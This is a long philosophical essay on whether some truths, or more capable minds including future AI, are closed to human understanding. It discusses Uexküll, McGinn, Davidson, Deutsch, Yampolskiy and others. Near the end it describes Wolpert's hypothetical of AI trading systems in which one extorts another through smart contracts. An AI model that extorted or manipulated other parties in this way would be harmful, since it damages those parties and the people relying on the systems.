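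Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) generalised this in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*. They compared two strategies for organisms that receive the same signals. An organism using "truth" works out the most probable state of the world behind each signal and chooses by the payoff of that state. One using "fitness only" chooses by the average payoff associated with each signal. With *n* possible signals, the probability that "fitness only" drives "truth" to extinction is at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1), assuming every possible assignment of payoffs to states of the world is equally likely. This minimum is 80% for 11 signals and 98% for 101.

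The mathematics is less damaging to accurate perception than the title suggests, because the "truth" strategy loses by ignoring its own uncertainty. Suppose a signal means a 60% chance of a territory worth 2 and a 40% chance of one worth 10. "Truth" treats the territory as worth 2 and prefers another that is certainly worth 4, although the first is worth 5.2 on average. An animal with an accurate idea of all the probabilities would choose the first territory, exactly as "fitness only" does. The payoff-tuned animal in the example also gets true, if coarse, information about the world, since its good signal reliably means three to six units.

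Manolo Martínez (2019), in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, objected that the argument works only for creatures that, like the tick, are driven by simple cues. He argued that an animal that must combine several kinds of information to work out what is useful does best if it first forms a picture of the world.

Berke, Walter-Terrill, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Flexible Goals Require That Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* that the earlier models gave each creature a single goal. A person may want a stick for a campfire one day and as a weapon the next, and the stick looks the same either way. In the paper's evolutionary simulations, the fittest perceptual systems became more accurate as the number of independent goals increased.

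The food example shows the same effect. Suppose the animal sometimes collects food for a purpose where more is always better, and the payoff equals the number of units. For that purpose, the quantity-tuned perceiver gets 5.5 on average and the payoff-tuned one gets 4.5. The quantity-tuned animal does better overall if this second need arises more than a third of the time.

This reply is sound, but it covers only features of the world that matter to some goal. We have no reason to expect selection to produce accurate perception of things that never affected survival.

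### The biologist who sees both the tick and the forest

Uexküll could report that only three of a mammal's many effects reach the tick because he knew about the others. He acknowledged that this knowledge came from a human viewpoint, writing that the surroundings from which a biologist cuts out the tick's Umwelt are "nothing else but our own, human environment". A biologist can identify what a tick misses by comparing its small Umwelt with the larger human one.

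Maturana made this comparison part of his theory. The observer sees both an organism and its environment, and calls the part that the organism can interact with its *niche*, which for the organism is all there is. His illustrations also include outside observers, such as the pilot's friends, who can see the runway. Similarly, the frog experimenters could interpret the fibres' responses because they could see what was moving on the hemisphere.

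The theory runs into difficulty when Maturana applies it to the observer, who is also a living system. If biologists know how real frogs work, then at least one kind of animal can know about things independent of itself. If they don't, their experiments cannot show that nervous systems are closed. *Distinguishing the Observer* (von Glasersfeld, 1990) quotes a similar objection from the German brain researcher Gerhard Roth. Roth argued that one can start from the observer and construct a biology, or start from an objective biology and explain the observer, but that Maturana contradicts himself by trying to do both at once.

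Von Glasersfeld answered that it is a mistake to demand a starting point from a circular theory, because it has none. He compared Maturana to a walker in thick fog on a glacier who finds after some hours that he is walking in his own footprints. Every step follows from the one before, and nobody can rise above the fog to see where the circle began. Maturana added that he was not a solipsist. He accepted that something must underlie our interactions, but held that we can say nothing about it. He considered human knowledge "bounded but unlimited", because people can always describe their own descriptions, and then describe those in turn.

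This removes the contradiction but weakens Maturana's case. A theory on which nerves do carry information about the world can be just as consistent, so consistency is no reason to prefer his. And if the frog experiments describe only the orderly experience of biologists, they no longer show that anything lies beyond human reach. Maturana still claims that parts of an animal's niche always lie beyond any possible contact with the observer, but it is unclear how he could know this.

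People can discover some of their limits without leaving their own Umwelt. Uexküll describes an experiment by Ernst Heinrich Weber in which the experimenter touches the back of someone's neck with the two points of a compass, set a little over a centimetre apart. The person clearly feels two points at first, but as the experimenter moves them down the back without changing the gap, they seem to draw together until they feel like one. With a ruler and a mirror, the person could see that the gap had stayed the same, and so use sight to discover a limit of touch.

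### Bat detectors and thermal cameras

Instruments extend this kind of discovery to things that human senses cannot detect. In 1938 the physicist George Washington Pierce and Donald Griffin, then a student, used Pierce's ultrasound detector to show that bats produce cries too high for people to hear. Bat detectors now turn such cries into audible clicks, and thermal cameras turn infrared radiation into colours on a screen.

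An Umwelt is the part of its surroundings that an animal can sense *and act on*, so these devices widen a person's Umwelt. Someone with a detector can count the bats in a dark barn, follow one to its roost and notice when it closes in on a moth. The devices arguably only translate, since the listener hears ordinary clicks and has no more idea than before of how the cry sounds to a bat. The colours on the screen are also a convention, and the manufacturer could have shown hot things in blue. But von Uexküll classed telescopes and microphones as "perception tools", and he asked only which things serve an animal as cues, not how they taste or smell to it.

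The effect of a signal depends largely on what its user does with it. If an experimenter released butyric acid whenever a deer crossed a distant road, the tick would drop as usual, unable to learn that the smell now meant something else. A person with a bat detector learns that the clicks stand for cries he can't hear, and acts on that knowledge.

The horse would come somewhere between the two. If a lamp over the stable lit up whenever the horse's owner missed a payment, the horse could learn, after enough sales, to expect a stranger with a trailer when the lamp came on. It could make this useful prediction without knowing anything about money.

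## The view that some truths are closed to human minds

Several philosophers think there are facts human beings will never grasp, however long they study, just as the horse might learn from a lamp to expect the trailer but would never get the idea of a debt from one. These philosophers believe that all creatures share one reality and that each kind of mind can grasp only some of it. For Protagoras, by contrast, a debt would not be part of the horse's reality at all.

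The American philosopher Thomas Nagel illustrated this in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) with people who have a permanent mental age of nine. Such people can never understand Maxwell's equations, which describe light and electricity. If nobody else existed, light would still behave as it does today, so there would be truths about it that no living person could grasp. One of these people who suspected this would be right, and Nagel saw no reason to think the rest of us are in a different position.

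Two other writers based similar claims on how minds are built. Jerry Fodor, in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), argued that if the mind has a definite innate structure, there are likely to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". The linguist Noam Chomsky, in *Reflections on Language* (1975), distinguished *problems*, which human minds can in principle solve, from *mysteries*, which they cannot. His work on language suggests why the ability and the limit might go together, since he held that the inborn structure that lets a child learn a human language so quickly also makes other possible languages unlearnable.

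### McGinn's definition

The British philosopher Colin McGinn gave the idea its usual name and definition in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind M is *cognitively closed* with respect to a property P if and only if the "concept-forming procedures at M's disposal cannot extend to a ...". Likewise, M is closed with respect to a theory if and only if those procedures cannot extend to an understanding of it.

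The definition concerns concepts, so most ignorance doesn't count as closure. Wolpert gives the example of a dinosaur named Bob who lived where Wolpert's house now stands. Nobody will ever know how many cells Bob had, but anybody can understand the question. A thing can also exist even if it is closed to a mind. Electrons existed before humans did, when there were only monkeys, which couldn't conceive of them. McGinn's first tenet in *Mysterianism Revisited* is that "unknowability does not imply non-existence".

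The limits of the senses do not imply closure either. People cannot see ultraviolet light, but they have a concept of it. McGinn contrasts them with a mind that can form only ideas copied from what it has sensed, which he calls Humean after the philosopher David Hume. Such a mind could never think of atoms. It might still notice that the pressure of a gas in a sealed vessel rises with heat and wonder why, but it could never find the explanation. McGinn uses this example to argue that a mind can recognise a problem whose solution is closed to it.

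He believes that people are in this situation when they ask how the brain produces consciousness. Some natural property of the brain must explain it, he argues, but people can look for that property only through introspection or the senses. Introspection shows them their experiences but not how these depend on the brain. The senses show the brain as an object in space, and no arrangement of things in space seems to explain why anything feels like something. Theorising doesn't help either, because people introduce new concepts to explain what they have observed, as they arrived at molecules by imagining very small objects. Explaining observations of the brain alone never requires consciousness, so it never requires the property that explains consciousness.

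Demircioğlu (2016), in *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, accepts that a realist must allow for closure, but points out that this doesn't show that anything is closed to us, or what it would be. He also argues that if the missing property is beyond the senses because it isn't spatial, McGinn has posited something much like Descartes's non-spatial soul, which McGinn himself rejects as supernatural.

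The last step has another gap, because it considers only physical observations. Researchers who scan a volunteer's brain while she reports a pain have both the pain and the brain activity in their data. McGinn may be right that no concept will ever connect the two, but this doesn't follow from what it takes to explain brain scans alone.

Closure depends on how a mind forms concepts, so more intelligence of the same kind need not remove it. McGinn says that descendants with far larger frontal lobes would be just as stumped by consciousness if they still built their concepts from perception and introspection. A summary of his views by Closer to Truth makes the same point by comparing language with pain. Language needs a more complex brain than pain does, but people find it easier to understand.

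### Do animals understand the questions?

McGinn supports the possibility of human closure with an analogy. Some things are closed to rats but open to monkeys, and others are closed to monkeys but open to people. Human minds are biological products too, he argues, so we should expect some things to be closed to them. Demircioğlu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, likens this to the philosopher Thomas Reid's argument that other planets might have life because, like the earth, they have sunlight and moons. Such an argument can make a hypothesis worth taking seriously but can't do much more.

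The American philosopher Daniel Dennett rejected the analogy between animal and human minds because animals do not understand even the questions. A monkey, for example, is not baffled by electrons. People do understand questions about consciousness and free will, so the monkey's case does not show that a mind can understand a question but never be able to understand the answer.

Dennett also appealed to the Library of Babel, an imaginary library that holds every possible book. He wrote that one of its books must be the best account of free will in fewer than five hundred pages of short English sentences. He suggested that if we can understand all the sentences, we could understand the book.

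That "must" assumes that English sentences can express the solution, which McGinn would dispute. A reader could also understand every sentence without understanding the book. A grandmaster can read every move of a 290-move win from an endgame database and still not understand why it works.

Bevandić (2017) explains in *Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument* that Uriah Kriegel went further than Dennett. Rats do not understand trigonometry, and they also have no trigonometric problems. Kriegel thought these facts were connected, because a question is defined by its set of possible answers. Someone who understands "What is John's weight?" may not know that John weighs 150 pounds, but knows that "150 pounds" would be an answer and "yes" would not. On this view, anyone who cannot conceive of what would solve a problem doesn't fully understand it, so McGinn cannot claim to understand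 the problem of consciousness if its solution is closed to him.

This works well for John's weight, where the form of the answer is clear from the question, but less well for "why" and "how" questions. People asked why children resemble their parents for thousands of years before anyone had the concept of a gene. They couldn't have listed the true answer among the possible ones, yet they evidently understood enough to know what puzzled them. Kriegel could reply that they didn't *fully* understand the question. But then people can be puzzled by a question they only partly understand, which is all McGinn's position requires.

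Demircioğlu defends the analogy differently. He grants Dennett and Kriegel, for the sake of argument, that people can understand questions about any property. He then distinguishes *linguistic* closure, which concerns properties that a mind can grasp only if it understands questions about them, from *non-linguistic* closure, which concerns properties for which that ability makes no difference. If animals have non-linguistic closure, their lack of language doesn't explain it, and having language doesn't protect people from their own.

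Dennett himself gave a reason to think that animals do have it. He accepted that a chimpanzee may easily grasp what a dog cannot. Neither animal can put a question into words, so the difference between them must come from something else.

This seems to be the right answer to the objection as Dennett stated it, and anyone who accepts that dogs and chimpanzees differ has to accept the answer. However, it preserves only a possibility, and a rather different one from McGinn's.

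 McGinn's example is a problem that people can state and cannot solve, whereas the dog has no inkling of what the chimpanzee knows.

People can at least refer to what they cannot grasp. McGinn (2021), in *Cognitive Closure De Dicto and De Re*, notes that someone can believe that the tallest man in the world is over eight feet tall without knowing who he is. Similarly, a person can think about "the property that explains consciousness", or "the plan by which this machine will beat me", without being able to form the concept or devise the plan. As far as anyone knows, a horse cannot think about "whatever makes the man sell horses".

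### Wolpert's case from biology

The analogy doesn't show how likely human closure is. Wolpert tries to show that it is very likely, beginning with the energy that thinking requires. Weight for weight, the brain uses more energy than any organ except the heart and liver. High intelligence is also very rare among species, which suggests to him that its drawbacks usually outweigh its benefits, or that "it is stupid to be smart". Evolution should therefore have given people only the abilities they needed as social omnivores on the African savanna. If a complete science requires an ability that was useless there and didn't come with a useful one, people will lack it.

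McGinn, in *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, gives much the same explanation for what he considers a biological law, that every organism can know some things and not others. Both writers have to explain why people can do quantum physics, which was no use on the savanna either. McGinn calls such knowledge a by-product of useful faculties, while Wolpert suggests that tools and culture enlarged the original abilities. Either could be true, but if useful faculties can have by-products, we can no longer infer the limits of human understanding from the resources a brain needs.

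Wolpert's second argument is the induction over species. Every other species we can assess lacks some ability it would need to understand the whole of physical reality, since none could follow even human science. He proposes to treat these species as data and apply something like Laplace's rule of succession. Let *p* be the unknown share of species that are deficient, and suppose that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. After *n* deficient species in a row, the probability that the next one is deficient is

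∫*p*ⁿ⁺¹d*p* ÷ ∫*p*ⁿd*p* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. For a million deficient species this is 1,000,001/1,000,002, which leaves people about one chance in a million of being the exception.

The rule would have failed badly on an earlier question. Suppose that, before people had any mathematics, an observer counted a million species without it and used the rule to estimate whether humans would ever develop it. The rule would have given a roughly even chance that at least one of a further million species would develop mathematics, but the odds against humans doing so would again have been about a million to one.

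The mistake is to treat species as interchangeable. Humans already had language and skilled hands, and a million species of beetle and fish provide little evidence about what an animal with both will do. Wolpert's own use of the rule has the same weakness, because humans are the only species in the sample with any science.

His conclusion may still be true. Developing some mathematics takes far less than understanding everything, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if a brain shaped by life on the savanna could understand everything. This argument is more persuasive than the calculation, and it doesn't depend on the million species.

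### Stronger machines and finite strings

Wolpert also looks for limits in mathematics. Computer scientists can define a machine that consults an *oracle*, an imaginary device that instantly answers questions no ordinary computer can settle. This machine still can't answer some questions that a machine with a stronger oracle could, and so on without end. Systems of axioms form similar sequences, each system stronger than the last. Wolpert argues that wherever human minds stand in such a series, there are stronger minds above them.

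Defining these machines does not show that anyone could build one. They are also poor examples of closure, because people understand what the oracle does and which questions it answers. Wolpert agrees, saying that if we can prove we lack a certain kind of knowledge, we can conceive of having it. He is looking for something we could not conceive of at all.

Wolpert's more unusual candidate is the form of human mathematics. Every mathematical statement is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, and every proof is a finite sequence of such statements. Human language has the same form. Wolpert finds it suspicious that the universe should fit a system that people developed for talking to each other. An ant that could describe the world only in pheromone trails might also conclude that it had the right notation. He asks whether there are ideas as basic as that of a *question* that people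 cannot have, just as a single-celled paramecium cannot have that one.

There are more sets of whole numbers than there are finite strings, so in any one language most of these sets have no description. This fact supports him, but nobody knows whether anything in nature depends on such a set.

Another, less troubling explanation for the coincidence is that finite strings may reflect a limit on communication that aliens would share, since any creature with limited time and memory can write down, check and pass on only a finite message. Mathematicians do study logics with infinitely long sentences, but they describe those logics in finite sentences. Wolpert replies that such descriptions only refer to infinite structures without capturing them. Even if he is right, mathematicians have used these descriptions to prove a good deal about those structures.

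Towards the end of the essay, Wolpert describes AI systems that trade through *smart contracts*, programs that carry out an agreement automatically and that outsiders can usually read in advance. If systems A and B have made such a contract, a third system, C, can demand money from A by threatening to *pay* A afterwards, depending on what A does under the contract. B knows about this offer, which can change how B behaves and leave A worse off.

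Because smart contracts can run any program, Wolpert infers from undecidability results that, even in theory, people won't be able to work out what networks of such systems will do. He recalls the "flash crash" of 2010, when simple trading programs helped cause the Dow Jones index to fall 1,000 points within minutes. He expects later versions to be far beyond our understanding, and in some ways to amount to intelligences more advanced than ours.

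These examples show that a result can be hard to forecast, which is different from closure. The extortion scheme is surprising, but a reader can follow it after a minute's thought. Nobody foresaw what the trading programs of 2010 would do together, but the programs were, in Wolpert's words, "very dumb", so this isn't evidence of a superior mind.

Wolpert expects our successors, biological or artificial, to arrive within 50 to 100 years, and proposes that we ask them whether there are things we cannot conceive of. We could understand a "yes", but we would mostly have to take their word for it unless they could also show us a result we could check.

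### Yampolskiy on superintelligent machines

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, applies the idea to superintelligent systems in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He makes two claims. The first, *unexplainability*, is that some of these systems' decisions have no explanation that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. The second, *incomprehensibility*, is that for some decisions no human could completely understand any 100% accurate explanation.

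He illustrates the first with a program that approves or refuses mortgages based on a hundred facts about the applicant. If the program reports all hundred facts and every weight in its network, it has given the applicant a copy of itself. If it reports only the two most important facts, it leaves out 98 others that contributed and might have changed the result.

A counting argument is meant to show that this holds generally. A useful explanation, like a compressed file, has to be shorter than the whole model without losing anything relevant. But there are eight strings of three binary digits and only seven shorter ones, including the empty string, so no method can shorten all eight and still tell them apart. The same is true at every length. Yampolskiy adds that a system could make only decisions it can explain, but it would then sometimes have to pass over the best decision.

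He supports the second claim by arguing that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, so it can never fully understand a mind with many more. He also compares people to the simplest machines in computer science, which cannot recognise some patterns that stronger machines can. For instance, a machine with a fixed number of states cannot check whether brackets balance if they can be nested to any depth.

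The argument depends heavily on the words "100% accurate" and "completely". By that standard the man doesn't understand his horse, because he can't account for every nerve impulse behind a single step. A disk full of random digits would also be incomprehensible, although there is no mind in it. The counting argument shows that some strings have no shorter form, but not that a machine's important decisions are among them. Yampolskiy's own chess example suggests that they aren't. A program that gives up its queen can explain why by showing that this forces checkmate in twelve moves, and this explanation leaves out nearly everything that happened inside the program.

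He also concedes that people with unlimited time may belong to the same class as the stronger machines, but says they will fail *in practice*. Nobody has unlimited time, so this is a serious claim, though it is not closure in McGinn's sense. Boudry and Vlerick, in *The end of inquiry?*, ask whether science would end by hitting a brick wall or by slowly getting bogged down in a swamp. McGinn's closure corresponds to the wall, and most of Yampolskiy's examples to the swamp. Boudry and Vlerick see no good reason to believe in the wall, largely because people can extend their minds with language and tools.

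### From closed truths to a closed mind

Suppose that some truths really are closed to people. It doesn't yet follow that a more capable mind is closed to them, any more than it follows that a neighbour is unknowable because he has read a book in a language one can't learn. The argument needs three further premises:

1. The more capable mind grasps some of the truths that are closed to people.
2. What it does, where this matters to people, depends on those truths.
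3. People cannot find out what they need to know about it without grasping those truths themselves.

The first premise doesn't follow from greater capability. A chess engine beats every grandmaster at a game whose rules and aims people fully understand. If McGinn is right about consciousness, a far more intelligent mind that formed its concepts as people do would be closed to the same things. A more capable mind can also be unable to conceive of what a less capable one experiences. McGinn thinks people cannot conceive of a bat's experience of echolocation, even though bats are more capable than people at very few things.

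McGinn himself doubts that any mind could be as far beyond us as we are beyond an amoeba. In *Limits of Intelligence*, he argues that reality is limited, so there is only so much to be intelligent about. Nobody can be vastly better at checkers than a good human player, and he thinks the same holds for logic, morality and chess. Chess is a poor example, because engines now easily beat grandmasters. Little evidence supports his guess that humans are nine tenths of the way to the limit. Still, his position is consistent, and it shows that someone can firmly believe some truths are closed to us without believing that a more capable mind would be.

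The second premise can hold for some of a mind's actions and fail for others. The man feeds his horse because it is hungry, and the horse knows about hunger. He sells it because of the debt, which the horse knows nothing about.

The third is the hardest to defend in general. Plato's patient could recognise a better doctor without knowing any medicine, but only because the doctor's predictions concerned something he could feel. If a more capable mind's plans depended on something closed to people, and had no effects people could recognise until it was too late, a good record on other matters would help little.

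## The view that language and tools remove any fixed limit

If there are truths that people cannot know, a more capable mind might act on them, and people would have little warning. Several authors have argued that there are no such truths, or at least that nobody has given a good reason to think there are. They accept that the brain is limited but deny that this sets a fixed limit on what people can know, because people also have languages, instruments, paper and each other.

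### Davidson on languages nobody could translate

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the philosopher Donald Davidson (1974) argued against the idea that two groups might divide up the world so differently that one group's thoughts have no counterpart in the other's. He noticed that people who describe such groups always do so in their own language. For example, Benjamin Lee Whorf thought the Hopi language was too alien to match up with English, but he explained in English what Hopi sentences mean.

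For Davidson, having concepts goes with having a language, so a mind with wholly alien concepts would speak a language that nobody could translate into ours. He questioned whether we could ever recognize it as a language, since any evidence that we can't interpret an activity at all is also a reason to doubt that it is speech. Davidson thought this was true but wanted to reach it by a fuller argument, because the short version seems to make translation into English part of the definition of a language.

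Suppose someone replies that the aliens' sentences are a language because they fit the evidence of the aliens' senses. Davidson argued that sentences which fit all possible evidence, past and future, are simply true. An alien scheme would then have to be "largely true but not translatable", and he doubted that we understand the word "true" in that phrase. The logician Alfred Tarski had proposed a test for any theory of truth for a language. For each sentence of the language, the theory must yield a statement such as this one:

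"Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white.

The words after "if and only if" translate the German sentence. If nobody can translate a language, nobody can write such statements for it. Davidson concluded that we cannot understand truth in a language independently of translation.

An interpreter wouldn't help. Suppose English speakers can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and a Saturnian tells them he is translating Plutonian. They have only his word for it, and they should start to wonder whether they have correctly translated what he said.

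Davidson then considered languages that people can translate in part. In his example, two friends watch a ketch sail past, and one of them admires the "yawl". A yawl is a similar boat with its small rear mast set further back. If the speaker has good eyesight and a clear view, his friend will decide that he uses the word differently rather than that he is wrong about the mast. Davidson thought all interpreters have to work like this, because they can't discover what a speaker means without assuming that most of the speaker's beliefs are true. He concluded that nobody could ever have good grounds for thinking another speaker's ideas *radically* unlike their own.

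If Davidson is right, anyone with grounds to say that a greater mind was talking would already agree with it about a great deal, so it would be false that people can know nothing of such a mind. But he accepted that translation can fail in places, and one failure is enough to do harm if the thing that can't be translated is the debt. He also set aside, in a parenthesis, the possibility that translation might work in only one direction. The horse and the man are such a case, because the man has words for oats, fear and most of what the horse seems to care about, while nothing the horse does could express a debt.

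People can also tell that a mind is more capable than theirs when it does not talk. A chess engine produces no speech to translate, and its opponents might follow Davidson in refusing to attribute concepts to it, but they can still tell that it plays better than they do because it beats them.

### Nagel's reply

Nagel thought Davidson had made what exists depend on what humans could recognise. He called this a form of idealism and found it "crazily self-important" in creatures who are such a small part of the universe. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, explains how the people with a permanent mental age of nine support this reply. If one of them argued as Davidson does, he would wrongly conclude that no truths were beyond them. General ideas such as *existing* and *being true* seem to apply even to things a person cannot form particular concepts of.

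Edward objects that this only explains why Davidson's conclusion is hard to believe, since Nagel never discusses the argument from Tarski. He also thinks Davidson wasn't an idealist. He imagines a child who knows how to play chess and asks why one of two players has resigned. The players use the board to explain that the winner could have forced checkmate in four moves. The child has every concept in the explanation, but something about the child's mind means he or she can never follow it. Similarly, a superior being's truths might all have English translations that no English speaker could understand. Davidson could say that our language can express every truth and still admit that we can't grasp them all.

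This is a fair defence of Davidson, but it means his argument gives little support to the hope that people could understand a greater mind. Tarski's test limits the theories of truth that we can write, but it doesn't rule out true sentences that we can't translate. Davidson's point about evidence is more secure. If we could make no sense of anything a being did, we would have no grounds for saying that it was speaking, although it might be.

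### Different ways to represent one thing

Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, begins the argument from tools by granting Fodor and Chomsky that the brain's structure restricts the representations people can form. He denies that this must make any part of the world unknowable to us, because different representations can stand for the same thing. One creature might locate a point by two coordinates, and another by dividing space into smaller and smaller frames. Even if neither could think in the other's way, both could find the point equally precisely. Similarly, a bat locates a fly by echoes and a frog by sight.

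The example works because the second creature can keep dividing frames. If it could split each frame into four only three times, it would have 64 frames and couldn't tell apart two points in the same one. So a restriction on the kind of representation a creature can form may be harmless, but a restriction on the number limits what it can distinguish. Brains are finite, so people seem to face this limit too.

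### Eight states and nine depths

Yampolskiy compares people to a simple machine that checks whether brackets balance. A string of brackets balances if each opening bracket pairs with a later closing one and none are left over, as in (()()). Suppose the machine reads a string once, from left to right, and has eight internal states and nothing to write on. It can then store information about the brackets it has read only in its current state.

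Now give it nine strings. One is empty, the next is a single opening bracket, the next is two, and so on up to eight. That makes nine depths for eight states, so at least two of the strings must leave the machine in the same state. Say that these are the strings of three and of seven opening brackets, and add three closing brackets to each:

- ((( followed by ))) balances.
- ((((((( followed by ))) does not, because four brackets are still open.

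The machine was in the same state both times when the closing brackets began, and it then read the same three symbols, so it must accept both strings or reject both, and it is wrong about one of them. The same reasoning applies to any two depths that share a state. Even a machine with a million states fails, because at least two of any million and one depths must share a state. No better way of representing depth would help, so this is a fixed limit of the sort that the argument from the horse requires.

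The limit disappears if the machine can write. Put the string on a tape, and let the machine move along it in both directions and cross things out:

1. Move right to the first closing bracket that remains, and cross it out.
2. Move left to the nearest opening bracket that remains, cross it out, and return to step 1. If there is none, the string does not balance.
3. When step 1 finds no more closing brackets, go back over the whole string. If any opening bracket remains, the string does not balance. Otherwise it does.

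The machine needs five states, one for each step and one for each verdict. That is three fewer than the machine that failed, yet it can check brackets nested to any depth if the tape is long enough. The crossing out is essential, because a machine that could move back and forth but only read would still fail beyond some depth.

In *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) introduced machines of this kind by comparing a person calculating to a machine with finitely many conditions. He described the tape as "the analogue of paper". Is a person more like the machine with the tape or the one without?

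What people can find out depends on what a head can do with paper, since people have paper. Vlerick remarks that nobody would judge the lifting power of a crane by the strength of its operator. McGinn had written that people walk easily, swim with effort and shouldn't even attempt to fly, and Vlerick answers that they fly in aeroplanes. Learning also extends what a head can do without paper. Someone who has learned to count and can keep a seven-digit number in mind can track ten million depths, with much the same brain as someone who has never learned any number words.

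McGinn could reply that working on paper only adds to the mind's power, whereas the problem of consciousness needs a new kind of concept. Vlerick thinks that tools also change how people reason. For example, Kant argued that the human mind could conceive of space and time only as independent and absolute, but Einstein, using mathematics and instruments, conceived of them differently.

### Having a theory without being able to picture it

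People can write down far more than they can grasp, so what they can know depends on what counts as knowing. In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) distinguish two abilities that they think McGinn and Chomsky confuse. *Representational access* is the ability to develop an accurate scientific description of something, and *imaginative understanding* is an immediate, intuitive grasp of that description.

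Their example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Each corner of a cube has three coordinates, each either 0 or 1, so a cube has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 corners. Each corner of a tesseract has four coordinates, so a tesseract has 16 corners. Four edges meet at every corner and every edge has two ends, which gives 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges. Most people can follow this, but even mathematicians may be unable to picture a tesseract as they picture a cube.

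Quantum mechanics is similar in that its predictions are extremely accurate, but physicists still find it very hard to make sense of. Boudry and colleagues point out that McGinn's main evidence, people's intense confusion when they think about brains and consciousness, concerns only intuitive understanding. It doesn't show that nobody will ever find the correct theory.

They add that intuition can grow. A beginner in quantum mechanics has to trust the mathematics, while an expert often senses that a result is wrong before finding the mistake. Comparisons help intuition grow, and one comparison can build on another. Ernest Rutherford likened the atom to the solar system. The solar system had itself once seemed bizarre, and Newton explained it by imagining a cannonball shot from a high mountain.

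Understanding a mind means grasping its reasons well enough to use them, as the chess player came to do with the rook sacrifice. This doesn't require a mental picture. By that standard, a physicist who uses quantum theory to predict a new result understands much of it, even if she finds it strange. So if people lacked only an intuitive grasp of a greater mind's ideas, they would lose less than it might seem.

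Boudry and colleagues also imagine alien anthropologists who visited the earth 40,000 years ago and reported that human brains, having evolved among slow, medium-sized objects, would never understand curved space-time. Human biology has not changed significantly since then, yet people now understand curved space-time, partly because they pool their knowledge. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientific community does. McGinn would therefore have to show that no possible combination of people and tools, including tools not yet invented, could bring us closer to explaining consciousness.

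The story is a good answer to anyone who, like Wolpert, infers the limits of human knowledge from life on the savanna. It is weaker evidence that there are no limits, because the history of science mostly records problems that people solved, and a concept nobody could grasp would leave no trace in it. The demand for proof also applies to both sides, since nobody can show that people will find a suitable tool for every problem. Vlerick concedes that some things may be beyond us, and denies only that this follows from having a limited brain.

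### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who founded the theory of quantum computing, makes a bolder claim. He relies on the fact that some machines with a tape are *universal*. A universal machine has a fixed list of states, but if its tape holds a description of any other machine, it can carry out that machine's steps one by one. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, uses this to answer the worry that artificial minds might become so good at thinking that people would be like insects to them:

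1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. Any computer with a universal set of basic operations can imitate any other.
3. The human brain is such a computer.
4. So people can think anything that an artificial mind can, given enough time and memory.
5. Technology can supply both.

The online discussion *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* opens with a passage from David Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that some of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if our brains are merely too slow or too small, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. He quotes Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." If our brains lack something that no amount of computing could supply, Deutsch thinks Rees is claiming that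 the world is not explicable, which amounts to an appeal to the supernatural.

But a thing can have an explanation that only some minds can grasp. A horse can't understand debts, though there is nothing supernatural about them. Deutsch would answer that a horse can't explain anything, whereas people made a single jump to being able to explain everything. His position depends on this claim, which computation theory doesn't settle. He calls it conceivable that there are several levels of universality, and only tentatively assumes that people reached them all at once.

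Being a universal computer also does little to set human minds apart. In a LessWrong forum discussion started by the pseudonymous writer DragonGod, about whether artificial minds could be different in kind from human ones, one commenter argued that an ant's brain is probably universal as a computer, given enough memory, but not as a learner, because learning depends on the program and not the hardware. Deutsch takes a similar view of apes, and guesses that somebody could install a human mind in one by making intricate changes to its neurons. If so, a chimpanzee fails at quantum theory because its program lacks something, and we need a further reason to think that ours lacks nothing.

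Patel raised the problem of differences between people in *David Deutsch*, an interview for his podcast. In one survey, more than a fifth of American adults couldn't do basic tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, and he asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, unless they have brain damage, they lack only the relevant culture and the wish to acquire it. He compared them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. Deutsch may be right, but the same answer could explain almost any failure, which makes the theory hard to test.

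### When time runs out

In the same interview, Deutsch conceded that people couldn't solve many travelling-salesman problems within the age of the universe. The task in these problems is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. For *n* cities there are (*n* − 1)!/2 possible trips, where (*n* − 1)! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to *n* − 1. The table shows how long it would take to try them all.

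| Cities | Possible trips | Person, one per second | Computer, a billion per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181,440 | about 2 days | less than a thousandth of a second |
| 21 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 39 billion years | about 39 years |
| 30 | 4.4 × 10³⁰ | about 10²³ years | about 140 trillion years |

A person could in principle solve the problem for 21 cities this way, but it would take longer than the age of the universe, which is roughly 14 billion years. The computer could finish it within a person's working life.

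A better idea can help as much as a faster machine. A method known since 1962 takes about *n*² × 2ⁿ steps. With it, the same computer could handle 30 cities in about 15 minutes, if it could store some 32 billion intermediate results.

Whether a gap in speed or memory can amount to a difference in kind depends on whether the weaker mind can add more time or memory. If a difference in kind is one that unlimited time would not remove, a gap in speed alone never qualifies, but a gap in memory does when the memory cannot be extended, as with the eight-state machine. In practice the distinction often doesn't matter, because decisions have deadlines. If the man is going to sell his horse on Friday, it doesn't help the horse that it could work out what a debt is in a million years.

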